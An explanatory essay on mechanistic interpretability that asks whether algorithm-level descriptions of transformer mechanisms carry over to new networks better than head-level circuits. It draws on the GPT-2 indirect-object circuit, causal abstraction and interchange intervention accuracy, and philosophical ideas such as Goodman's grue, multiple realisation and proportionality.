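# Do high-level descriptions of neural network mechanisms generalise better than detailed circuits?

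## What is a mechanistic claim, and what would it mean for it to carry over to new cases?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on very many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are good. No programmer decides what any one weight is for, so researchers have to find out afterwards by experiment. A mechanistic claim is a statement about which internal parts of a network take part in some behaviour, or about what those parts compute.

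Most mechanistic claims rest on one network and a narrow set of inputs. People usually want to apply them to a larger network, to the same network after more training, or to untested inputs. Whether a claim still holds in these cases could depend on how it is worded. "Head 6 in layer 9 copies the name" and "the network outputs the name that occurs only once" can both describe the result of the same experiment, but one may fail in another network while the other holds.

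### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models today are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, which its layers update in turn. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), each of which reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

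Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each position up to that point, and gives more attention to positions that match better. It then copies over a processed version of the information at those positions, called the "value". An MLP works within a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Heads are usually labelled by layer and then head number, both counted from zero, so "9.6" is head 6 in layer 9.

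### Ablation, patching and circuits

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose a task that a simple rule can solve. GPT-2 small receives the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the sentence's indirect object. The team filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the network by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The task remains a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it on the same network.

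Ablating a part means switching it off to see what the network can no longer do. The crudest way is to set the part's output to zero, but this gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the average output as a baseline. They therefore replaced the output with its mean over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. Since no name occurs twice in those sentences, the mean keeps information about the grammar but not about who was mentioned before.

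Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the network on two sentences, such as the one above and a version in which Mary gives the drink, then reruns the first sentence with one activation copied in from the second. If the network's preference shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the choice of name depends on information in that activation. Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, which tests one connection at a time by letting the copied activation affect only a chosen later part of the network.

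These experiments produce circuits. A network can be drawn as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a small piece of that graph that reproduces the network's behaviour on one task. Its faithfulness is the share of the full network's performance that remains when the researcher disables or corrupts everything outside the circuit. There is no fixed threshold for faithfulness. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full network's performance.

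### One circuit at four grains

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching to find three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) that directly raise the score of the correct name. They call these heads name movers. On average, the heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among a head's top five outputs in over 95% of trials, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

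Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers towards Mary. They are active at the end of the sentence, where they attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the subject, John. They are therefore called S-inhibition heads, with S standing for subject. When the researchers patched these heads, the name movers' attention shifted back to John. The S-inhibition heads depend on duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred earlier. The induction heads in turn depend on previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it.

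The circuit also includes negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit, and eight backup name movers, which take over the copying when the regular ones are disabled. Because of these backups, ablating all three regular name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. In total, the circuit has 26 heads in seven roles.

With all other heads ablated, the 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full network's logit difference. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later measured 0.895 on their own sentences. Both scores are high, but they do not settle which heads matter. Wang and colleagues found that a circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, did about as well on faithfulness. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network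 differently, and found some for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 26 heads therefore do not account for everything in the network that is relevant to the task. The MLPs are an obvious candidate for what is missing, since the circuit analysis leaves them intact and the network gives the wrong name a higher logit when all of them after the first layer are ablated.

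One can state the same findings with more or less detail, and the amount of detail is the grain of the description.

| Grain | What one would claim about GPT-2 small | What another network would need for the claim to hold there |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 feed the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0; heads 2.2 and 4.11 feed the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9 | The same connections between the same heads |
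| Named heads | The task depends on 26 heads, among them 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 | Heads in the same places that matter for the task |
| Head roles | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from it, name movers copy the other one | Heads with these roles, in any place, linked in this order |
| Algorithm | Find the repeated name, suppress it, output the other | Any parts at all that carry out these steps |

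The bottom row's description, "find the repeated name, suppress it", is simple partly because it omits how the model picks out what to suppress. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send two signals, one tied to the name "John" and one tied to the place where "John" first stood. They estimated the weight of each by patching in sentences with one or both signals altered, and found that the logit difference was roughly 2.31·P + 0.99·T. Here P is 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when the experimenters invert it. T is defined the same way for the name signal, but is 0 for an unrelated name. So suppression in GPT-2 small depends mostly on position in the sentence and only secondarily on the name.

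*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that, at the most detailed extreme, every network has a trivial explanation, which is the complete trace of its computation on a given input. The trace is exact and is a valid proof that this input gives this output, but it is useless for most purposes because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

### Location claims, function claims and Marr's levels

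Researchers often call the top rows of such a table "low-level" and the bottom rows "high-level", but these labels combine two separate differences. The first is how fine-grained a claim is. The second is whether it is a location claim, about which parts of a network take part in a behaviour, or a function claim, about what those parts compute.

Claims about location and claims about function can each be coarse or detailed. "The heads that write the answer sit in the last three layers" is a coarse location claim, and the list of 26 heads is a detailed one. "The network suppresses the repeated name" is a coarse function claim, while the formula with 2.31 and 0.99 is about as detailed as function claims get. Role names such as "name mover" combine both kinds of claim, since they describe a computation and also imply that single heads carry it out.

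Evidence for a claim about location can therefore hold up while the matching claim about function does not. Nainani and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences with a short remark about the recipient, such as "Mary was happy", inserted just before John hands over the drink, so that both names occur twice. An algorithm that removes every repeated name would have no name left to output, but the network still favoured "Mary" about 89% of the time. The circuit the researchers found for this behaviour contained all the original heads, with 92% overlap in edges. A function can also persist while its location changes. Tigges and colleagues followed Pythia-160m, an open model with saved copies from many stages of training, and saw head 4.6 acquire the name-moving role and later lose it, while the overall sequence of steps stayed the same.

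Much of the talk of levels goes back to David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who proposed three ways of analysing any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. Marr's example was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures that approximate the solution, and the implementation level describes how these are physically realised. For the indirect-object task, the problem is to predict the recipient, the three steps in the last row of the table are an algorithm, and the heads and edges implement it.

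Marr's levels separate kinds of question, so they are closer to the distinction between function and location than to grain. Ku and colleagues put circuits and activation patching at the implementation level, which suits a list of heads better than a list of roles. The higher levels fit even less well, because, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes, researchers must interpret a trained network's activations before they can apply these levels in more than a trivial way. Until then, the only "representations" are raw vectors, and the only "algorithm" is the network's whole computation from input to output, which is the trace. An algorithmic claim about a network therefore depends on an interpretation, and two researchers may interpret the network differently.

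### Goodman's new riddle of induction

Inferring from tested cases to untested ones is induction, and philosophers have long known that its success depends on the words used to describe the evidence. The standard treatment is Nelson Goodman's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that a piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the generalisation that all copper does, but a man in this room who is a third son does not support the generalisation that all men in this room are third sons. The two inferences have the same form, so their form cannot explain the difference.

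Goodman sharpened the point with an invented word, "grue". Fix some future time *t*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first examined after *t* would be green under the first generalisation and blue under the second.

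Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" because its definition mentions a time, since whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a language treats as basic. "Bleen" means blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen", so for that speaker the definition of "green" mentions a time. We therefore can't use a word's grammar or meaning to decide whether it is suitable for generalising to new cases.

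A claim or category is projectible when its observed cases give good reason to expect the same in unobserved ones. Goodman thought that what makes some words projectible is entrenchment, meaning their repeated use in past predictions. People have made a great many predictions using "green" and hardly any using "grue". When two hypotheses have equally good records, Goodman favours the one whose word is better entrenched. This describes how people choose more than it justifies the choice. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, published online by Cambridge University Press in 2022, argues that entrenchment fails as a solution, though the problem would remain even if it does.

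The indirect-object circuit provides a real example of the riddle. Two descriptions of it are "the network suppresses the name that occurs twice" and "the network suppresses the name of whoever acts in the last clause". Both pick out John in all the original test sentences, so the network's answers there fit both equally well. The descriptions imply different answers only when Mary's name also occurs twice. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on their own set of such sentences and found that it still usually preferred "Mary", as the second description implies. But it preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%, so repetition clearly matters too and neither description is fully correct.

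### From one trained network to others

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, describes generalisation as a problem of samples and populations. A psychologist tests some people to learn about people in general, and has some idea of what a representative sample would be. An interpretability researcher tests one model with a particular architecture, starting weights and training data, and it is unclear which other models the result should apply to.

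Whether a claim about a network is projectible depends on how the new case differs from the old one. Trott notes that the position of a head within its layer is arbitrary. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so shuffling the heads would not change what the network computes. The finding that head 9.6 moves names in GPT-2 small therefore gives no reason to expect the same of head 9.6 in a separate network trained from scratch. But if someone trains GPT-2 small itself a little further, 9.6 still refers to the same head with slightly altered weights, so it is a sensible guess that the head still moves names.

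Three kinds of new case matter here. The first is a network that is larger, trained from different random starting weights, or trained for longer. The second is a network that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular purpose, as deployed models usually are. The third is the same network given inputs unlike those in the original experiments, such as the sentences where Mary's name occurs twice.

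Entrenchment helps only modestly with any of them, because the field is young and few of its terms have much of a record. "Induction head" probably has the best record, since researchers have found heads that fit the definition in models of many sizes. "Name mover" has a shorter record, although Tigges and colleagues found such heads in the Pythia models.

To say that a mechanism has carried over is to say that the new case has the same mechanism, but people disagree about what counts as the same, and more experiments alone will not settle that. One example comes from small networks that learn modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*). These networks often place each input number *a* on a circle at the angle 2π*a*/*p*. Some of them, nicknamed "clocks", then add the two angles to get the point at 2π(*a*+*b*)/*p*. Others, nicknamed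 "pizzas", take the midpoint between the two input points. Earlier researchers treated these as different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat them as two versions of one algorithm, in which groups of neurons each narrow the answer down to a set of candidates and the network picks the number that the sets have in common. Both sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether clocks and pizzas share a mechanism, because the two differ in their individual operations but follow the same abstract algorithm.

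A claim that two mechanisms are the same therefore needs a criterion for sameness, and that criterion must specify the level of detail at which they are compared. Trott lists five ways two circuits might correspond, from the function of their attention heads to the point in training at which they appear. Causal abstraction is a more formal candidate for claims about algorithms. Under this criterion, a simple model describes a network if interventions on the model have the same effects as interventions on the matching parts of the network.

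## How is a high-level description of a network stated and tested?

Causal abstraction comes from general work on causal models. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) defines when two causal models at different levels of detail are consistent, meaning that they agree about the effects of interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) adds the idea that each high-level variable should stand for its own group of low-level ones. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) extends the theory to neural networks.

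In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) compare four algorithms that the language model Alpaca might be running to solve a task. The model receives a lower bound, an upper bound and a price, and should answer "yes" only if the price lies between the bounds. The examples below use this task with numbers between 0 and 20, the range that Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

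### Causal models, interventions and alignment maps

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each, which is a rule that computes its value from other variables. One causal model for the price task has the two bounds and the price as inputs, and two intermediate variables, "the price exceeds the lower bound" and "the price is below the upper bound", each either true or false. The output is "yes" if both are true. A neural network is also a causal model, though a far larger one. Its variables are the activations, and the weights determine the mechanisms.

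An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and overrides the mechanism that would normally compute it. Suppose the bounds are 5 and 10 and the price is 7. If a researcher sets "the price exceeds the lower bound" to false, the output becomes "no", although the price is still 7. Ablation and activation patching are interventions on the network.

Comparing the two models requires an alignment map, which assigns a separate group of activations to each variable of the simple model and gives a rule for converting those activations into the variable's value. The simple model ignores any activations outside these groups. The map is obvious for inputs and outputs, since the prompt contains the three numbers and the higher logit decides between "yes" and "no". For intermediate variables, researchers have to find the map by experiment.

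Call the network N and the simple model M. Write τ for the translation of network states into states of M, and ω for the translation of interventions. M is an exact abstraction of N if, for every input *x* and every permitted intervention *i*,

τ(N with *i*, run on *x*) = M with ω(*i*), run on τ(*x*).

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result into a state of the simple model. On the right, the researcher first translates the input and the intervention, then runs the simple model. Both procedures must give the same state.

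Only some interventions can be permitted, because others have no high-level equivalent. Beckers and Halpern describe a low-level model with a variable for each voter and a high-level model with only the total vote of each group. Setting one person's vote does not fix the group's total, so it is unclear which high-level intervention it should correspond to. The two models are consistent only if interventions on single voters are excluded. The same problem arises in neural networks. A researcher could set an activation to a value it never takes on any input, and the high-level model would have nothing that corresponds to it.

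### What an abstraction leaves out

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any alignment map of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Each makes the description coarser, so they make the idea of grain precise. In the price task, a network might represent the margin by which the price exceeds the lower bound, perhaps 2 dollars for one input and 17 for another. The simple model merges all positive margins into "true". This is valid only if later parts of the network treat margins of 2 and 17 dollars the same way.

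A coarser description is sometimes better. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red and nothing else. Saying that the bird pecked because a target was crimson, rather than because it was red, is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

Abstraction holds trivially at both extremes of detail. Every network is an exact abstraction of itself, and a model that maps inputs directly to outputs, with no intermediate variables, can represent any network's behaviour. A high-level model describes the mechanism only through its intermediate variables, so a test has to target those variables.

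Exact abstraction is possible in small cases. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand for a task with four shapes, in which the answer is "true" if the first pair and the last pair both match, or if neither does. The simple algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With three possible shapes there are only 81 inputs, so they could check every permitted intervention, including the 531,441 combinations of one input with replacement values from two others. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case. A large language model has far too many possible inputs for such a check, and the match is rarely perfect.

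Researchers therefore settle for approximate abstraction, which measures how closely the two sides of the equation agree. They must choose how to score the similarity of two states, how much weight to give each intervention, and how to combine the scores into one number. Taking the average is common, but they could also take the worst mismatch. A description that fails badly on a few rare interventions would still score well on average, but poorly if judged by its worst mismatch.

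### Interchange interventions and a worked example

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the simple model on the base, but sets one variable to the value it takes on the source. The researcher then runs the network on the base, but replaces the activations that the alignment map assigns to that variable with their values on the source. This second step is activation patching, with the addition that the simple model gives a definite prediction of the patched network's output. The method also solves the problem of meaningless interventions, because the network itself produces the patched-in values when it runs on the source.

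Two different algorithms solve the price task. The boundary algorithm uses the two true-or-false checks described above. The midpoint algorithm finds the middle of the range, measures the price's distance from it, and answers "yes" if that distance is less than half the width of the range. For a lower bound *L*, an upper bound *U* and a price *P*, the condition |*P* − (*L*+*U*)/2| < (*U* − *L*)/2 holds exactly when *L* < *P* < *U*. The algorithms therefore give the same answer to every ordinary question, so a network's answers to such questions can't show which algorithm it uses.

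Let the base have bounds 5 and 10 and price 7, and let the source have bounds 0 and 20 and price 17. Both algorithms answer "yes" to both inputs. Under the boundary algorithm, the researcher swaps "the price exceeds the lower bound". Its value is true in the source, as it was in the base, and 7 is still below 10, so the prediction is "yes". Under the midpoint algorithm, the researcher swaps the distance from the midpoint. The source's midpoint is 10, so its distance is 7. The base's range is only 5 wide, which gives a half-width of 2.5. Since 7 is more than 2.5, the prediction is "no". (Wu and colleagues' version swaps the midpoint itself. The base's price of 7 is then compared with a midpoint of 10, and the distance of 3 also gives "no".)

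If the patched network answers "yes", the patched activations do not hold the distance from the midpoint. But this result alone is weak evidence for the boundary algorithm. The boundary variable was true in both inputs, so patching activations unrelated to the task would also leave the answer at "yes". Two more source inputs help test the boundary algorithm. With bounds 8 and 10 and price 7, the price is too low, so the boundary algorithm predicts "no". The distance from the midpoint is 2, so the midpoint algorithm predicts "yes". With bounds 1 and 4 and price 6, the price is too high but still above the lower bound, so the boundary algorithm predicts "yes". The distance from the midpoint is 3.5, so the midpoint algorithm predicts "no".

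Each row below gives the predicted answer to the base question (bounds 5 and 10, price 7) after a swap from the source named on the left.

| Source: bounds, price | Activations hold "exceeds lower bound" | Activations hold distance from midpoint | Activations hold the finished answer | Activations are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20, 17 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 8 and 10, 7 | no | yes | no | yes |
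| 1 and 4, 6 | yes | no | no | yes |

No two columns are the same, so these three swaps can distinguish four hypotheses about what the activations hold. This applies only to the activations tested, so a network that fails the midpoint test at one layer could still compute the distance somewhere else.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely match any column perfectly, so researchers run many swaps and count the matches. For one variable *V* and a set of inputs X, interchange intervention accuracy is

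IIA = (1/|X|²) · Σ over all *b*, *s* in X of [ τ(N(*b*; *V* from *s*)) = M(*b*; *V* from *s*) ].

Here |X| is the number of inputs, *b* is the base and *s* is the source. N(*b*; *V* from *s*) is the network's output on the base after the swap, and M(*b*; *V* from *s*) is the simple model's. The square bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they do not. In practice, researchers sample pairs instead of running all of them. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, so IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the simple model agree.

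### Distributed alignment search

The example so far works only if someone knows which activations to swap. Early researchers tried groups of neurons one after another. This is slow, and it can fail to find the variable because networks often spread a variable across many neurons and use each neuron for several variables.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the problem in a network with two neurons. The network receives two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. The neurons compute *h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂, and the output is "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four input combinations.

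If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), swapping the variable "first input" gives the simple algorithm two 1s, and it outputs "true". If the researcher assumes that the first neuron stands for the first input, the swap replaces *h*₁ = −0.34 with 0.60. The sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The mismatch comes from the alignment map, not the algorithm, because each neuron mixes both inputs. Only a direction that involves both neurons represents the first input cleanly.

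Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. Its central step is the swap

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source.

The vectors r_base and r_source are the activations at one place in the network for the base and source inputs. The rows of the matrix Q are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Multiplying a vector by QᵀQ keeps only the part that lies along the directions of these rows. Multiplying it by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest, because the identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged. The formula therefore replaces the part of the base's activations along these directions with the corresponding part of the source's.

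In the two-neuron network, the right Q is the single row (0.94, 0.34). The base's activations, (−0.34, 0.94), have no component in that direction because the first input is 0. The source's component is (0.94, 0.34), and adding it to the base's activations gives r_new = (0.60, 1.28). These sum to 1.88, which exceeds 1.8, so the network now outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

For a real network, nobody can read off Q from the weights, so DAS learns it:

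1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, chooses one of its variables, and picks a layer and token position where the network might represent it.
2. The researcher draws many pairs of base and source inputs and uses the algorithm to compute the correct output after each swap.
3. The network processes both inputs, and the formula above combines their activations using the current Q, which starts out arbitrary.
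4. The network finishes processing the base with r_new in place of r_base, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the algorithm's.
5. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, adjusts Q to reduce the loss, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

Training changes only Q, not the network's weights or the algorithm, so the network does not learn a new way of doing the task. Training searches for directions in which a swap already has the effect that the algorithm requires. The researcher must choose the number of directions in advance, although Wu and colleagues developed a version that learns this number too. The final IIA should be measured on pairs not used in training. Geiger, Wu and colleagues reported scores on the training pairs for their main experiments, which makes those scores somewhat less convincing.

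### What does an IIA of 0.90 mean?

An IIA of 0.90 means that the network's output matched the algorithm's in 90% of the tested swaps, not that the algorithm accounts for 90% of the network's computation. The score also doesn't show whether the failures are scattered at random or include every case in which the price is close to a bound.

The score has to be compared with a baseline, because many swaps in a yes-or-no task match by luck, and swapping irrelevant activations produces a match whenever the algorithm predicts no change. When Wu and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, IIA was about 0.50 for the boundary algorithms and 0.60 for the other two. With learned directions, the best scores were 0.90 and 0.86 for the boundary algorithms, and 0.70 and 0.72 for the other two, which they rejected. A score of 0.70 is therefore poor on this task. The network's own mistakes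 also limit the score. Alpaca answered only 85% of the ordinary questions correctly, so an algorithm that is always right can't match it much more often than that.

An algorithm can score well even when the network runs a different one. Suppose a network runs the midpoint algorithm perfectly, and the boundary and midpoint algorithms make the same prediction for 90% of the sampled swaps. The boundary algorithm would then score 0.90 with the same activations, despite being wrong about what those activations represent. To distinguish the two algorithms, the test needs to include many swaps for which their predictions differ, like the three in the table.

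Wu and colleagues take an IIA of 100% to show that an algorithm correctly describes the network's causal structure, though other algorithms may do so too. Rubenstein and colleagues had already noted that their theory gives no criterion for choosing among several exact descriptions.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a case of this in BERT, an older language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 1.00. But within the directions they had found for this variable, they could also isolate the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT apparently stored the identities of both words there, and swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. In a network trained on a version of the matching-pairs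 task, the same check scored about 0.51, close to chance, so that network did seem to store whether the pair matched.

A low score is also ambiguous. The algorithm may be wrong, the search may have stopped at a poor Q, or the network may represent the variable in a way that no set of straight directions captures. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues cite "onion" representations in small recurrent networks as an example of the last.

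Every IIA score depends on the inputs used to measure it. Wu and colleagues used only bounds that were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors outside that range. Their scores apply only to that range, and it would take a further inductive step to conclude that Alpaca uses the same algorithm for wider gaps, other currencies or longer prompts.

An IIA score also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. In Geiger, Wu and colleagues' experiment with matching pairs, a search over groups of whole neurons in the first layer found a best score of 0.60 for the algorithm that checks both pairs. DAS, which allows directions that combine several neurons, reached 1.00 for the same algorithm on the same layer of the same kind of network. Allowing more maps can never lower the best achievable score, and for Alpaca the full matrix of directions already had 16.8 million adjustable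 numbers. This is one reason critics argue that good abstractions are too easy to find.

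## Why might high-level claims carry over more widely?

Causal abstraction tests whether a high-level description fits one network on a chosen set of inputs. It gives no reason to expect the same description to fit a different network. Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when they asked how a person and an octopus could both be in pain despite having such different brains.

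### Multiple realisation

In 1967 Hilary Putnam challenged the theory that pain is a state of the brain. As Kim (1992) recounts in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Putnam argued that a defender of the theory would have to find a physical and chemical state that can occur in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses, but cannot occur in any creature incapable of pain. Putnam thought no such state exists. If he was right, pain has multiple realisations, meaning that different physical states amount to pain in different animals.

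In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences. He argued against the thesis that all true theories in fields such as psychology and economics should eventually reduce to physics. One of his examples, which Loewer discusses in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (2009), is Gresham's law, the principle that people hoard good money when bad money enters an economy. Metal, paper and electronic money have little in common physically, but economists can still confirm the law and use it to explain events. An algorithm could be like money, since different heads in different networks could carry out the same steps.

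However, some low-level explanations apply to cases that high-level ones do not cover. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives the example of a computer error. If a fault in the program causes the error, the explanation applies to every machine running that program, whatever its hardware, but if vibration causes it, the explanation applies to every machine with that hardware, whatever its program. Similarly, the claim that attention heads compare queries with keys is about implementation, but it holds for every standard transformer on every task.

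### What the numbering of heads shows

A head's number within its layer is the clearest case of a detail that does not carry over, because the order of the heads is arbitrary, as Trott pointed out. Before training, every head in a layer receives random weights drawn in the same way, and training then treats the heads alike. Suppose someone retrains GPT-2 small from new random weights, and exactly one head in layer 9 of the new network moves names. Each of the 12 heads is equally likely to be that head, so the old number, 6, has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

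Longer lists are much less likely to be right. Suppose the new network again has two name movers in layer 9 and one in layer 10. There are 66 possible pairs in layer 9 and 12 possible heads in layer 10, so the list "9.6, 9.9 and 10.0" has a 1 in 792 chance of being right. Adding the four S-inhibition heads, two in layer 7 and two in layer 8, lowers the chance to less than 1 in 3 million.

The symmetry argument counts against labels such as head numbers, but not against detail in general. A researcher could describe exactly what a name mover head attends to, and how strongly, without giving its number, and the argument would not apply to that description. It also does not apply to layer numbers. Each layer uses the output of earlier layers, so layers are not interchangeable, and a mechanism's depth in the network may well carry over.

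### Proportionality

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with as much detail as the effect depends on and no more. In his example, a bird pecks at anything red, so "the target was scarlet" is too detailed as the cause of a peck and "the target was coloured" is not detailed enough. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, developed a related idea based on interventions, that a good explanation identifies the changes that would alter the effect.

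In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build on Woodward's approach. They take explaining something to mean identifying what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened under different conditions. If any head that copies names could replace head 9.6 without changing the network's answer, the answer depends on the copying and not on which head does it. A description that omits such irrelevant details can't fail in a new network just because those details have changed.

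Critics doubt that proportionality selects the right level. Laura Franklin-Hall compares a variable with the values "red" and "not red" to one with the values "scarlet" and "cyan". Changing either variable changes whether the bird pecks, so both seem proportional, although the second is more specific. Requiring the values to cover every possible target would exclude the second variable, but it can make causes too broad. If tickling also makes the bird peck, "the target was red or someone tickled the bird" covers more cases of pecking than "the target was red", but few people would prefer it as an explanation.

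Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object that causal claims involve a contrast. The bird pecked because the target was scarlet rather than blue, but not because it was scarlet rather than crimson. Once the contrast is clear, the extra detail does no harm. For an engineer who wants to edit GPT-2 small, "head 9.6 rather than head 9.7" may be the right answer.

Both objections make proportionality a weak guide to generalisation. More basically, it concerns only what makes a difference in the system under study. A detail that makes no difference in GPT-2 small may matter in another network.

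### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, argued in 2013 that a coarse description of a system can contain more causal information than a detailed one. They called this causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, is the number of bits that the system's state provides about its next state when an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often.

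Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from state 4 it always returns to 4. If an experimenter starts the system in each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits. Knowing the starting state leaves log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty if that state is 1, 2 or 3 and none if it is 4, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

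We can now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and rename state 4 as B. Each state then always leads to itself. Setting each state half of the time gives 1 bit, so the coarse description scores higher.

The main objection is that the two calculations use different interventions. Setting A and B equally often means setting state 4 half the time, rather than a quarter of the time as in the first calculation. If the experimenter sets states 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time, the detailed description also gives 1 bit. Merging states cannot add information if the interventions stay the same, so the apparent gain comes from the rule that weights all states equally.

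Even without this objection, effective information would not settle whether high-level descriptions generalise better, because it compares two descriptions of the same system. A description could score well on it and still be false of another system.

### Probability and content

A simpler argument for coarse claims needs no theory of causation. If a fine claim entails a coarse one, the coarse claim is true whenever the fine one is. It is therefore at least as probable in every new case:

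P(coarse) ≥ P(fine).

The claim that head 9.6 moves names implies that some head in layer 9 moves names, which implies that some head moves names. Each claim is at least as likely as the one before it to hold in another network.

But the more probable claim also tells us less. Karl Popper stressed that the more a theory rules out, the more it tells us and the less probable it is. For example, "Some part of the network does something" would carry over to every network but would be useless.

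An example shows the trade-off. Suppose a new network has 12 layers of 12 heads, and exactly one of the 144 heads moves names. Suppose also that we estimate from experience with similar networks that this head has a 40% chance of being in layer 9 and an 80% chance of being in the last four layers (both figures are invented). The last column divides the probability given this experience by the probability of being right by guessing at random.

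| Claim about the name mover | Heads it leaves open | Probability by blind guessing | Probability given experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is head 9.6 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 4.8 |
| It is in layer 9 | 12 | 8.3% | 40% | 4.8 |
| It is in layers 8 to 11 | 48 | 33.3% | 80% | 2.4 |
| It is numbered 0 to 3, in any layer | 48 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.0 |
| It is somewhere in the network | 144 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

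Widening the claim from layer 9 to layers 8 to 11 doubles its probability but allows four times as many heads, so the ratio of probability to heads falls by half. Narrowing the claim to head 9.6 lowers its probability but leaves the ratio unchanged, because experience gives no information about which head in the layer it will be.

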